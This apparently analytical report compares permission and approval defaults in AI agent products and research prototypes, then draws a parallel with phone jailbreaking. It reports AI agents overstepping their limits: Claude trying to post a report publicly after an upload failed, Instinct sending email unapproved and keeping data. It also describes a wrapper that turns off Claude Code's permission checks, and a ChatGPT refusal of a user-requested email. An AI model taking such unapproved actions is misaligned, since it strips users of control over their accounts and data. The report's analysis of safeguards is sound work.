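Anthropic also had commercial reasons to prefer auto mode. It said that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long jobs running for hours, and that Team and Enterprise users who adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests. This figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, because the keenest programmers probably adopted it first and might have submitted more anyway. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful code.

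Anthropic's rollout started with subscribers on flat monthly fees and reached customers who pay by the token last. We would expect the opposite order if the company mainly wanted to sell more computing. In September, it also gave up income from the reviewer by extending free review from subscribers to most Enterprise and API use. Anthropic seems to have been trying to keep customers and increase their use over time more than to bill for extra tokens, although subscribers who hit their limits can move to a more expensive plan.

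### Is it a weaker default?

Measured by how many decisions people make, Claude Code's default became much weaker, since users once approved every edit and command and now approve very few. A person who sees each command may learn what the agent tends to get wrong, and can object for reasons an automated reviewer couldn't know, such as a promise to a colleague. A flaw in a widely used reviewer also affects all its users at once, while human mistakes are scattered.

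The other way is to count the dangerous actions that get stopped. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked it. A tired user might have approved that. The reviewer caught 83% of overreaching actions in the March sample, so a person would have to catch more than that to do better. In the experiments on approval prompts described earlier, participants refused between 13.6% and about 60% of the actions they should have stopped. The experiments used different cases, so the comparison is rough. At the 81% miss rate found in the outside stress test, any reasonably attentive user would do better than the reviewer.

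The second count deserves more weight, because a prompt that people approve without reading protects nobody. For shell commands and network requests, the August change amounts to a change of reviewer, and it was probably an improvement for most users. But edits inside the project folder used to wait for approval, and most now go through without review, so the default is weaker there. The harm is usually small, because version control can undo a bad edit, but not everyone who uses a coding agent has set it up.

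The change is mixed evidence about the influence of demand. Anthropic said it designed auto mode around users' desire not to be interrupted, and its usage data supported this. But many users had long wanted fewer prompts, and Anthropic waited until it had a model that could do the reviewing rather than making bypass mode the default. Sessions on Anthropic's older models, which auto mode doesn't support, still start in Manual mode.

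## Consumer assistants and agent frameworks compared

OpenClaw's default for commands was looser than those of the leading coding agents. Comparing OpenClaw with consumer assistants and the frameworks programmers use to build their own agents helps show whether it is an oddity or typical of a certain kind of product.

### ChatGPT gained access but kept its prompts

OpenAI replaced its consumer agents during 2026. In July it closed Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, after about ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). The agent in Atlas could use sites where the user was logged in, but OpenAI did not let it run code, download files or open other apps. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

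ChatGPT's agent mode is also no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Michael and Roesner had found no permissions to set in that mode. OpenAI now directs users to a "cloud browser" that runs on OpenAI's computers. By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens each new website, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms, which makes it stricter on this point than agent mode.

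OpenAI then quickly expanded where the cloud browser could be used. In July, it told users to keep to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now describes a sign-in form that sends the password straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing.

On December 2, OpenAI went further with "dots", assistants that keep working between conversations. A dot can now sign in with passwords the user has saved, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). It is designed to ask before a payment or booking, and it leaves password changes and money transfers to the user. But the user approves a login only once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. If a user lets a dot sign in to a shop's website to track a parcel, it could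 also place an order from that account. The main protection against an unwanted order is then the dot's rule about asking before it pays.

That day, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announced dots for Plus subscribers worldwide and described them as enabled by default for Enterprise customers, whose administrators can opt out.

Another approach lets the agent work in the user's own browser. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT's Work mode could fill forms, send messages and download files in open tabs, while Chat mode could only read the tabs. The agent in Atlas had not been allowed to download files.

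These changes fit user demand reasonably well, since most errands on the web need an account. They also fit a plan to launch with narrow access and widen it as safeguards become ready. OpenAI loosened the tools and accounts layers but kept prompts on the approval layer.

### Instinct and the email nobody approved

Instinct, an invite-only assistant from the start-up Spear Street Technology, had wide access from the beginning. Users text it to book travel, shop, schedule meetings and manage their inboxes. SC Media reported that it connects to email, messages and calendars and can use a device's audio, location and screen. Its terms of service gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" license to train AI on users' material, according to ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026). The terms also authorized the assistant to enter binding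 agreements on a user's behalf.

In August, several testers complained about Instinct. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that Katie Jacobs Stanton, a venture investor, found it had sent a harmless email without asking. Another tester disconnected an inbox and still received summaries of it hours later. Instinct also refused at first to delete Gmail data it had stored. Most accounts of these complaints trace back to one TechCrunch article of August 24, so they don't independently confirm each other.

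The testers had accepted wide access when they connected their accounts. They were upset in large part because Instinct acted without asking, or kept their data after they withdrew access.

Instinct could also fetch sign-up codes from the inbox to finish a task. Captain Compliance points out that an agent able to do this can read everything else in the mailbox. Websites send these codes to check that the account's owner is present, so an agent that reads them can get past other companies' security checks as well as its user's.

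The late summaries may have come from copies of emails the company had already made, since disconnecting Gmail stops a company from fetching new mail but doesn't delete those copies. Larger companies have related problems. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found that a reopened session kept its permission to read or delete files in a folder. They found no way to withdraw the permission within the app, short of uninstalling it. Xcelcor notes that users of OpenAI's dots cannot view or delete individual memories, and that turning off memory in ChatGPT doesn't erase what a dot already has. Besides a prompt to approve access, users need a way to end it.

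Spear Street told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously, according to Captain Compliance. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) is marked as revised on August 26, two days after the TechCrunch article. The timing suggests a response, though the policy doesn't list what changed. The revision could not have settled Stanton's complaint, because a privacy policy governs what the company does with data, not whether the assistant asks before it sends an email.

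Despite the complaints, the company was raising $250 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about five times the figure reported some weeks earlier. Users also continued to find the product valuable. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) called Instinct extremely good and described feeling both more excited and more uneasy about it than about any earlier AI product.

Instinct is therefore good evidence that people will accept wide access in return for a capable assistant. It is weaker evidence that demand loosened a default, because the wide access was in place before most users arrived, so the founders could at most have anticipated what they wanted. The praise was also not for email sent without approval, which people seem to have tolerated.

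### Constant prompts or checks nobody can see

Michael and Roesner offer one reason users so often face a poor choice. They started with 30 papers and proposals and kept 21 systems that give individual users some say over an agent's permissions. Eight were described in peer-reviewed papers, twelve were described in preprints, and one was an open-source program.

They classified each system by how the user states a rule, how the software turns it into a form it can apply, and how it enforces the result. For example, a user's rule might be that an agent can give their passport number only to airlines.

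| Step | Some of the possibilities |
|---|---|
| Stating the rule | The user writes it in plain words, picks from a menu such as "always", "once" or "never", or writes a structured rule |
| Translating it | The software uses the rule exactly as given, a model converts it into code, or a model guesses the rule from the task |
| Enforcing it | Ordinary code checks each message, a model judges it, or the user decides each time |

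A rule in plain words is easy to write, but a model may wrongly take "airlines" to include a travel agency. A structured rule is more exact, but few people want to learn how to write one. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, while a model may be fooled by text in the message it is judging.

Twelve of the 21 systems were designed to reduce the user's work, eleven had rules with a formal basis, and twelve enforced their rules predictably, but no system had all three properties.

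The five commercial agents mostly went to one of two extremes, either asking the user for approval again and again or relying on a model whose decisions the user could barely see or adjust. Codex was more open than most because its automated reviewer was a visible setting and off by default. But the setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have the model review file edits while approving emails personally. ChatGPT's chat mode used a model to add restrictions, and it refused to send an email that imitated a prompt injection even though the user had asked it to.

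Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and the products did better at this than the proposals.

The commercial part of the survey covers products from only two companies, and the researchers could not inspect the code. They attribute Claude's unapproved email draft to a hidden automated reviewer, partly because Claude, when asked, said it had inferred permission from the request. A model's account of its own behavior is poor evidence, and a fixed exemption for drafts could have produced the same log entry. But a user couldn't have told these explanations apart, which supports the researchers' complaint about transparency.

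With so few alternatives on offer, choosing an automated check over constant prompts is weak evidence of wanting less control.

### When one program starts another

An agent framework is software that programmers use to build or run agents. It adds a person, the builder, between the developer and the user. The developer chooses a default, the builder may change it, and the user gets the result. Hightower explains that in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, for example, the builder sets one of two permission policies as the default and can override it for each tool.

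According to Digital Applied (2026), most frameworks start with few restrictions and leave users to add more. Its example is Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research. In June, Nous added a "Blank Slate" option that starts with only file tools and a terminal, but the permissive setup remained the default.

Docker, whose software many programmers use to package and isolate applications, made a different choice for its agent framework. According to Docker, read-only tools run without approval by default, and all others need the user's approval. Users can instead choose a mode, formerly called `--yolo`, in which nearly everything runs without approval.

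A careful default protects users only if the program they start leaves it in place. Paperclip is an open-source *wrapper*, a program that starts and controls another. It manages a group of AI agents as if they were employees of a company and wakes them at intervals to work. It can run Claude Code, among other agents.

When Claude Code runs unattended, by default it refuses any action that needs approval. Paperclip also runs Claude Code unattended, but its document *Claude Code* lists the setting `dangerouslySkipPermissions` as true by default. This turns on Claude Code's optional no-approval mode, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

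Paperclip's stated reason is that the runs are "headless", meaning no one is at the screen. It applies the same default to OpenCode, another coding agent, so that runs don't stall on prompts. In OpenCode, the setting lets the agent access folders outside its project.

In April, Paperclip's documentation described the setting for Claude Code as "dev only", and an example configuration from that month had it switched off. By June, the documentation listed the default as true. This doesn't prove that Paperclip weakened the default, since the software may have defaulted to true all along.

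Paperclip also won't resume a session in system folders such as the root of the disk, and by default it stops a run after 300 turns. Neither limit does much to restrict a command once the agent is working in an ordinary folder.

Paperclip's *Human control at agent speed* also advertises approval gates, at which an agent waits for a person before it publishes a post, sends an email or spends above a threshold. An owner can skip command prompts and still use these gates, which may be more useful to someone who doesn't want to read shell commands. But in Paperclip's description, the agent prepares the decision and submits it, so an agent with an unrestricted shell and a working mail login might send the email without submitting it first. UT Austin lecture slides similarly warn that when a program contacts an outside service directly, the request bypasses the agent's permission rules.

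Other developers have kept the checks in place for unattended runs. ConnectOnion, a small framework, applies the same policy whether or not anyone is watching, and refuses any request that nobody is there to approve. In its Auto mode, an unattended agent can edit files in its own folder but can't read or write outside it. Snowflake, a data company, advises users to keep normal approvals on for overnight tasks, because a stalled task is safer than a runaway one. To avoid stalls, a user can run a new task once and approve the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without prompts.

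Paperclip uses the same agent as Anthropic and can use the same models, so better models can't explain why its default is looser than Anthropic's. Demand for unattended work probably explains part of the difference, since few people would want a scheduler whose agents stopped at the first command. But ConnectOnion and Snowflake serve people with the same need, so it doesn't force developers to turn the checks off.

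### The defaults side by side

The table lists the most recent known defaults and includes a month for any that may have changed since. The entries for Instinct are based on press reports and testers' accounts. According to OpenAI, the Chrome extension for Codex has broad permissions in the browser but adds its own confirmations.

| Product | Tools | Approval | Sandbox | Accounts and credentials |
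|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT dots | A browser, a computer of its own and connected apps | Asks before new websites, logins, payments and bookings | Runs on OpenAI's computers | Apps the user connects; approved logins last until they expire |
| Codex in Chrome | Web pages, downloads, bookmarks | Codex's own confirmations and site lists | Works in the user's own browser | Sites where the user is already signed in |
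| Claude with Gmail | Reads, drafts and sends mail | Asked before sending (August); automated reviewer due in most Claude apps from late October | Little effect, as the mail is on Google's servers | The connected Gmail account |
| Instinct (August) | Email, messages, calendar, shopping, travel | Testers report email sent without approval | Can use the device's screen and audio | Connected accounts, including sign-up codes |
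| OpenClaw (November) | Files and commands | None for commands on the owner's machines | None for the owner's main conversation | Whatever the owner connects |
| Paperclip running Claude Code | Claude Code's tools | None for commands | Optional | The owner's Claude login or key, and any secrets added |
| Docker's agent framework | The builder chooses | Reading is free; everything else asks | Optional | The builder supplies them |
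| ConnectOnion (Auto mode) | The builder chooses | An unanswerable question counts as refusal | Unattended runs can't read or write outside the working folder | The builder supplies them |

Nearly all of these products have wide access. They differ much more in whether a human or a model reviews an action before it runs.

### What the loosest products have in common

Seven makers produce these eight products. Three of them, OpenClaw, Paperclip and Instinct, let an agent send messages or run commands with no apparent review. All three are small firms or volunteer projects. The established companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Docker, all keep some review, as does ConnectOnion, the only other small maker.

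The pattern is suggestive but could easily be chance. If size made no difference, all three makers with loose defaults would be among the four small ones about 11% of the time (4 of 35 equally likely arrangements). The sample also isn't random, because small products with strict defaults rarely get news coverage, whereas Instinct's behavior became widely known because testers complained.

Open source explains less, since only two of the four open-source makers (OpenClaw, Paperclip, Docker and ConnectOnion) ship loose defaults, and Instinct ships them without being open source. All four also serve mostly technical users, under licenses that typically disclaim liability. Because these three traits occur together, it isn't possible to tell from these products which one matters. Studying an open-source assistant for beginners would help separate them, as would studying a commercial agent that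 is made for experts and whose maker accepts liability.

A developer's potential losses may influence its defaults more than the disclaimers in its license do. Docker has business customers who might leave after an accident, whatever the license terms. Instinct could presumably be sued, but as a young company whose value has multiplied in weeks, it has more to gain from impressing people than from protecting its existing business. This would explain the apparent effect of company size, and it fits the earlier model of when developers benefit from loosening restrictions.

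None of these traits alone can explain why a default changes. OpenClaw was open source and had equally technical users in both March, before it dropped its command prompts, and April. OpenAI was already a large company in July, when its cloud browser could not sign in anywhere, and it was still one in December, when dots could use saved passwords. The timing must depend on something else, such as complaints, the developers' own tastes or new safeguards.

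User demand can't fully explain the differences between products either. People who use ChatGPT or Docker's framework presumably dislike interruptions as much as Paperclip users do, but the agents in those two products still ask before they act.

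## Permission designs that interrupt less

Developers who cut approval prompts in 2026 mostly either had an automated reviewer approve actions or let them run unchecked. Researchers have worked on other ways to interrupt people less. If these work, developers can meet the demand for fewer interruptions without giving an agent unlimited power, and a no-approval default is harder to blame on users.

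| Design | What the user supplies | What the system decides | What enforces the limit | Shipping default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in advance | "Allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action | Which kind an action belongs to | Software between the agent and its tools | Claude Code and Codex support rules, but users have to write their own |
| Learned permissions | Past answers to requests | What the user would probably answer | Varies; the main study left this open | No, research prototypes |
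| Staged file changes | A final yes or no, and rules for sensitive files | Which changes to undo along the way | The file system | No, research prototype |
| Separate account or machine | The account, and whatever the user shares with it | Nothing | The account provider or operating system | Separate machines in ChatGPT's dots; the user's own accounts are the norm |

### Rules written in advance

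A user who is tired of approving emails one at a time might prefer to write a rule once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the simulated-day experiment mentioned earlier, Ting Yan tested whether such rules protect people. None of the 113 participants worked in software. Eleven of the agent's 18 scripted actions were necessary for the day's email, travel and errands. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond what those tasks required.

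One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide. The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
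| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After a correction for multiple comparisons, their difference from the first group remained statistically significant, but their difference from automated review did not. The time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance, though a longer trial might show a saving, since people write the rules only once.

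The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, which postponed the decision. Participants avoided about seven prompts, five of them because the actions fell outside the four categories and ran without any rule. When the postponed questions arrived, participants mostly agreed. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

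Some of this reluctance to commit makes sense, because a single rule for "sending" has to cover both a reply the user asked for and a public post announcing that the user is away. For reading private information, 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked only overreach there, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

The automated-review group had a similar problem. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had refused the ten actions it was unsure about, it would have blocked all seven, along with three actions the user needed. Participants were worse than the model at catching overreach in this test, but eighteen scripted actions are too few to recommend automatic refusal.

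Rules also need software that recognizes which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that labels each tool from its name and description. In a simulation on a set with many deliberately difficult tools, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The study of participants used labels that Yan had checked by hand, so its results don't include these errors, which a real product would add.

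Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which the user writes a request in plain words, such as access to July's calendar, and a model turns it into a formal permission that the user can check and edit. This makes setup easier, but access can be hard to withdraw when permissions overlap, because a user who removes one may still have another that covers it.

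### Predicting the user's answer

If people won't write useful rules, software could infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data the assistant was about to pass to a tool, such as a passport number for a booking, participants could allow or refuse the sharing, either just that once or always.

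The researchers combined two prediction methods. One gave a language model the person's earlier answers, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. The other found people who had answered similarly and used their choices to predict the person's missing answers, much as a film recommendation service does.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. Always predicting "share" would have been correct 69% of the time but would have missed every refusal. With no earlier answers from the person, the system was correct only 66.9% of the time, but it still identified most refusals. With one to four earlier answers, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

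The system granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which could expose their data. It also refused 14.8% of the requests they had granted, which could stop the agent from finishing a task. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed, so a shopping assistant relying on it would often have been unable to pay. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth.

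A developer could modestly reduce prompts by having the system act only when it is confident. Accuracy then rises to 94.4%, or about one wrong decision in eighteen, but the system decides only 25.9% of requests and the user has to answer the rest.

These figures also cover only people's "always" and "never" answers. For data that a task needed, about 55% of answers were for one occasion only, and the researchers left those out of the test. This was reasonable, since "just this once" isn't a standing instruction, but it means we can learn little from the accuracy figure about the cases in which people most wanted to decide for themselves.

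Learned permissions take little setup, but they require extra model calls and a record of the user's choices. Wu and colleagues did not build the part that would enforce the predictions. Michael and Roesner describe no learned permission system in the five commercial agents they examined.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Salerno and colleagues warn that users may repeatedly approve requests out of fatigue or haste. This is a more basic objection to these systems, because the software may learn a policy that users never wanted.

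Suppose a user would refuse ten requests in a hundred if they read them all, but reads only one in five and approves the rest unread. The record will contain about two refusals and 98 approvals. Software that copied those decisions exactly would allow about eight of the ten unwanted actions, yet would look highly accurate if its developer tested it against the same record. Once it stopped asking about those actions, the user would also have fewer chances to correct it.

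*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns in roughly this way. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more careful elsewhere after three refusals there. In the test setup, an approval rate of at least 90% also marked the developer as preferring fewer interruptions. The tired user above would easily meet that threshold, and would still meet it after reading every request and refusing all ten. The average Claude Code user, who approves more than 90% of prompts, would meet it too.

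The test of Hedwig couldn't detect this problem, because the researchers trained it on decisions they invented for two imaginary developers, one cautious and one permissive. For the cautious developer, Hedwig requested approval for all four changes that another model had classified as needing it, plus two that didn't. Claude Code with written instructions requested approval for two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four unnecessary requests and Claude Code made none. Hedwig therefore tended to request approval too often, but the evidence is weak because each run had only 11 changes and no human users.

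One reply to the objection is to have the software learn only from deliberate choices, as Wu and colleagues did by using "always" and "never" answers. Their participants had also just answered questions about privacy, which probably made them more careful than usual. Learning from deliberate choices helps with fatigue but not with misunderstanding. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and software that predicted their choices perfectly would share it just as often. People may also choose "always" just to get rid of a prompt, as their use of "don't ask again" in coding agents suggests.

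Software can also check whether the user is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time. The software could then give little weight to approvals from someone who has just missed a planted error. But planted errors add interruptions, and users may resent being tested by their own assistant. In a less intrusive version by Shukla and colleagues, Hedwig considers how carefully the developer reviews changes.

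Another option is to limit the harm from a wrongly learned preference. Hedwig checks fixed prohibitions before it consults anything it has learned, so no number of approvals can open a folder that the developer has put off limits. Developers can also withdraw a single learned preference without resetting the rest. However, Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update their rules from one-off decisions and give users no way to prevent or reverse the update.

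It seems safer for an agent to learn from refusals than from approvals, since people rarely refuse out of habit. But refusals can be ambiguous. A person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that one file or to any plan that needs the password. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and it was unclear whether that approach respected what the practitioner had meant to forbid.

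The objection rules out loosening permissions automatically based on ordinary clicks, but not using past approvals to suggest a narrow rule. The user still has to confirm the rule and might do so carelessly, but that is one visible decision they can later reverse.

### Deciding after the work is done

All of these designs need a decision before the agent acts, when the user knows least about what will happen. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that postpones most decisions until afterward. The agent appears to edit and delete files as usual, but its changes go into a holding area and the originals stay untouched. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and either commits or discards them.

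YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected. If a cleanup script deletes the documentation, the agent can see that, go back a step and try something else. A snapshot can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS asks before a command opens a sensitive file. The prompt names the file, which is easier to judge than a line of code.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 small tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in ten tasks, and in the other one the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The deletion was still in the holding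 area, so a user could have rejected it.

That last protection depends on the user reading the list, and the researchers used a program in place of a person. Someone who approves commands without reading them might also commit changes without reading the list, especially after a long session that touched hundreds of files. But the survey by Salerno and colleagues gives some reason to expect more care, since 73.9% of practitioners said they check an agent's changes by hand, while fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully. People may overstate both, but they seem more interested in checking what an agent did than in reading its requests.

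On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone and 0.4 for Codex, and the agent completed 99% of the tasks. The prompt count leaves out the final review. It also predates Claude Code's switch to automated review, so the reduction in prompts compared with the current default would probably be smaller.

YoloFS read and wrote files at almost the normal speed, and committing more than 100,000 files after a large programming job took an extra 3.5 seconds. Its practical drawbacks are greater than this small slowdown. It runs only on Linux, and an agent's overnight work doesn't reach the user's real files until someone commits it. The researchers connected YoloFS to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, but they found nothing like it listed among the built-in protections of the six coding agents they surveyed in spring 2026.

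Staging can undo overwriting and deletion, which made up 83% of the 207 harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed. The rest were leaked secrets, which staging can't undo. It also can't recall an email or cancel a payment, since neither takes place in the file system. Yan similarly proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel any reversible action. An email program could hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, but this helps only if the user is watching.

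### An account or machine of its own

A simpler way to reduce prompts is to limit what the agent can damage. The user could create a separate email address for the agent and forward only travel confirmations to it. The agent could then sort the bookings and write to hotels from its own address without asking each time. It couldn't delete mail in the user's own account or read password-reset messages there, and the mail provider would enforce these limits regardless of the model's output. An attacker who slipped instructions into a forwarded message would have access to much less private data.

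The main drawbacks of separate accounts are setup work and lost capability. Someone has to create the account, decide what to share and keep the forwarding rules up to date. An agent with its own mailbox also can't clear out the user's inbox, which may be the reason the user wanted an agent. Separate accounts therefore suit people who want few interruptions much better than people who want wide access.

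None of the studies above tested separate accounts, but the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give a rough idea of what a separate machine could prevent. In 42% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks, the damage reached files outside the project the agent was working on. An agent on a separate machine with only a copy of the project couldn't have touched the user's other files.

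In 41 of the same 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs such as running tests, and some let agents delete project files or leak login details that users had shared with the sandbox. Running an agent on a separate machine also leaves whatever users share with it exposed. ChatGPT's dots run on OpenAI's computers by default, which protects the user's laptop, but people sign the dots in to their own accounts so the dots can run errands there.

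## Phone jailbreaking and rooting: features spread, restrictions stayed

Since 2007, some phone owners have bypassed the restrictions on their phones to get features that the makers didn't offer. The makers responded mainly by building those features themselves. Some also offered an official way around the restrictions, but makers nearly always kept the restrictions on for everyone else.

### What owners gained and gave up

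An iPhone normally runs only software Apple has approved and keeps each app in a sandbox, away from other apps' data. **Jailbreaking** exploits a flaw in Apple's software to remove these limits, giving the owner root access and letting them install programs Apple doesn't allow. The first jailbreaking tool appeared within days of the iPhone's release in summer 2007. By February 2008, owners of jailbroken phones had Cydia, an installer that worked much like an app store.

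**Rooting** means gaining the same administrative control over an Android phone. Android already let people "sideload" apps, or install them from outside Google's store, so fewer people needed root access for that. People rooted their phones to delete apps that a carrier had preinstalled, make full backups or change how the system worked. Some replaced the whole operating system, which usually requires unlocking the bootloader. This program starts the phone and, when locked, loads only software the maker has signed.

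Owners who jailbroke or rooted their phones gave up some protections. A malicious program with root access can read data that the sandbox would otherwise block. Owners of jailbroken iPhones often stayed on an old version of iOS because updating would undo the jailbreak, so they missed security fixes. Installing other system software on a Samsung phone permanently disables Samsung's payment app, even if the owner later relocks the bootloader.

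Jailbreaking was also a single option for people who wanted different things, much like Codex's "yolo" option. Someone who only wanted a different keyboard had to weaken the protection around everything else on the phone.

### Apple built the features and kept the lock

Several of the most popular things about a jailbroken iPhone later became standard.

| Feature | On jailbroken iPhones | From Apple | Limit that Apple kept |
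|---|---|---|---|
| Apps from other developers | 2007 | July 2008 | Apple reviews each app, which then runs in a sandbox |
| Quick switches for Wi-Fi and other settings | 2008 or 2009, with SBSettings | September 2013, in iOS 7 | Until 2017, users couldn't choose which switches appeared |
| Keyboards from other developers | 2012 or 2013, with Fleksy Enabler | September 2014, in iOS 8 | No internet access unless the user grants it |

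Apple met the demand for other keyboards without removing the sandbox. A keyboard can record everything a person types, so a malicious one could send private messages to a stranger. Apple let people install other keyboards but blocked their internet access by default, and it switched back to its own keyboard for passwords.

It is harder to show that jailbreaking caused these changes. Android had allowed third-party keyboards since 2009, so Apple may have been responding to a competitor. Some of the delays were also very long. For example, people could restyle app icons on jailbroken phones in about 2008, but Apple didn't offer a version of this until 2024. Still, Apple clearly paid attention to jailbreakers, since it hired at least two prominent ones and regularly credited others with finding security flaws.

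Apple also kept closing the flaws that made jailbreaking possible. In October 2015, a team called Pangu released a jailbreak for iOS 9, and Apple blocked it with an update seven days later. Security was one reason to do this. Income was another, because Apple takes a commission on App Store sales and a jailbroken phone could install pirated copies of paid apps.

A US legal exemption for jailbreaking did little to change Apple's restrictions. In July 2010, despite Apple's opposition, the Librarian of Congress exempted jailbreaking a phone to run lawfully obtained apps from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks. But the exemption didn't require Apple to make jailbreaking possible, and Apple still reserved the right to refuse service for a modified phone. In 2024, a European competition law led Apple to allow other app stores in the European Union, which years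 of jailbreaking had not done.

### A minority that shrank

In 2009 Jay Freeman, the creator of Cydia, estimated that four million people had installed it, or about 10% of iPhone and iPod touch owners. Freeman was well placed to count, but he had an interest in making Cydia look popular, and some of those people had probably stopped using it.

In February 2013, people downloaded the jailbreaking tool evasi0n more than seven million times in four days. Apple had by then sold about half a billion iPhones, iPads and iPod touches, so if each download represented one device, about 1.4% of them were jailbroken with evasi0n in those four days. The share of devices in use that were jailbroken was probably higher, since many of the devices sold were no longer in use and others had been jailbroken with earlier tools. These figures can't give a precise peak, but they suggest jailbreakers were always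 a fairly small minority.

The number later fell, though nobody has a reliable count of how far. Freeman closed Cydia's paid store in December 2018, after saying it was losing money. By late 2026, Apple had reached iOS 27, while the most up-to-date jailbreaking tools supported only up to iOS 26.0.1, and that version only on phones with chips from 2018 and 2019.

Jailbreaking probably declined partly because it had less to offer. Freeman said in 2017 that it had once provided features that were almost the reason to own the phone, but now provided only minor modifications. It probably also declined because it became much harder, as Apple strengthened its software and flaws became too valuable to give away. In 2015, the exploit broker Zerodium offered a million dollars for a way to break into iOS 9 remotely.

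If people stopped jailbreaking because Apple had built the features they wanted, most of them never objected to the restrictions themselves, and developers of AI agents could satisfy similar users with better features. If they stopped because Apple had made jailbreaking too difficult, the demand may still exist. Google's Pixel phones stayed easy to unlock throughout this period, so figures on how many Pixel owners unlocked their phones over the years would help distinguish the two explanations.

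### A worm and a quarter of a million accounts

Some people with jailbroken iPhones installed a program that let them log in to the phone from a computer. Every phone came with the same login password, and many owners never changed it. In November 2009 Ashley Towns, a young Australian programmer, released a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that used the password to get in and replace the phone's wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Towns said nearly all the phones he initially found still had the original password. Within weeks, someone else released a more harmful worm that used the same weakness and targeted customers of a Dutch bank.

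The victims had chosen to remove Apple's protections, so they were presumably more technical than most phone owners, but they still left a dangerous default in place. This suggests that a loose default may be harmful even when a product's users are experts.

A larger theft followed in 2015. Palo Alto Networks' *KeyRaider* describes malware that spread through add-ons for jailbroken iPhones, mostly in China. The malware intercepted the phone's communication with the App Store and copied the owner's Apple username and password. WeipTech, an amateur group of iPhone users, found 225,941 stolen accounts in the thieves' database and copied about half of the entries before the site's administrator noticed them. Over 67% of the stolen accounts came from one uploader, who mainly repackaged popular tools with the malware inside. At least one victim's phone was also locked, with a message saying whom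 to contact to unlock it.

The thieves stole the accounts to give other people free apps. Two add-ons charged their users' purchases to the stolen accounts, and Palo Alto Networks estimated from download figures that about 20,000 people used them. That is roughly 11 stolen accounts per user. The riskiest thing many of the victims had done was install a file manager from a source without strict security checks.

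KeyRaider didn't affect iPhones that their owners had left alone, so Apple could point out that its default was safe.

### HTC's customers won an option

The clearest case of public protest changing a phone maker's policy is HTC, a Taiwanese company that was then a leading maker of Android phones. HTC did not lock the bootloaders on its early smartphones but did on later ones, according to The Register (2011). Customers complained on HTC's Facebook page, and the company replied that it was listening. The Next Web's *HTC Considers Lifting Android Bootloader Lockdowns* (2011) reported nearly 600 comments on that reply in under seven hours.

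A day later, on May 26, HTC's chief executive, Peter Chou, cited overwhelming customer feedback and promised that "we will no longer be locking the bootloaders on our devices". BGR's *HTC to not lock Android bootloaders going forward* (2011) printed his statement in full.

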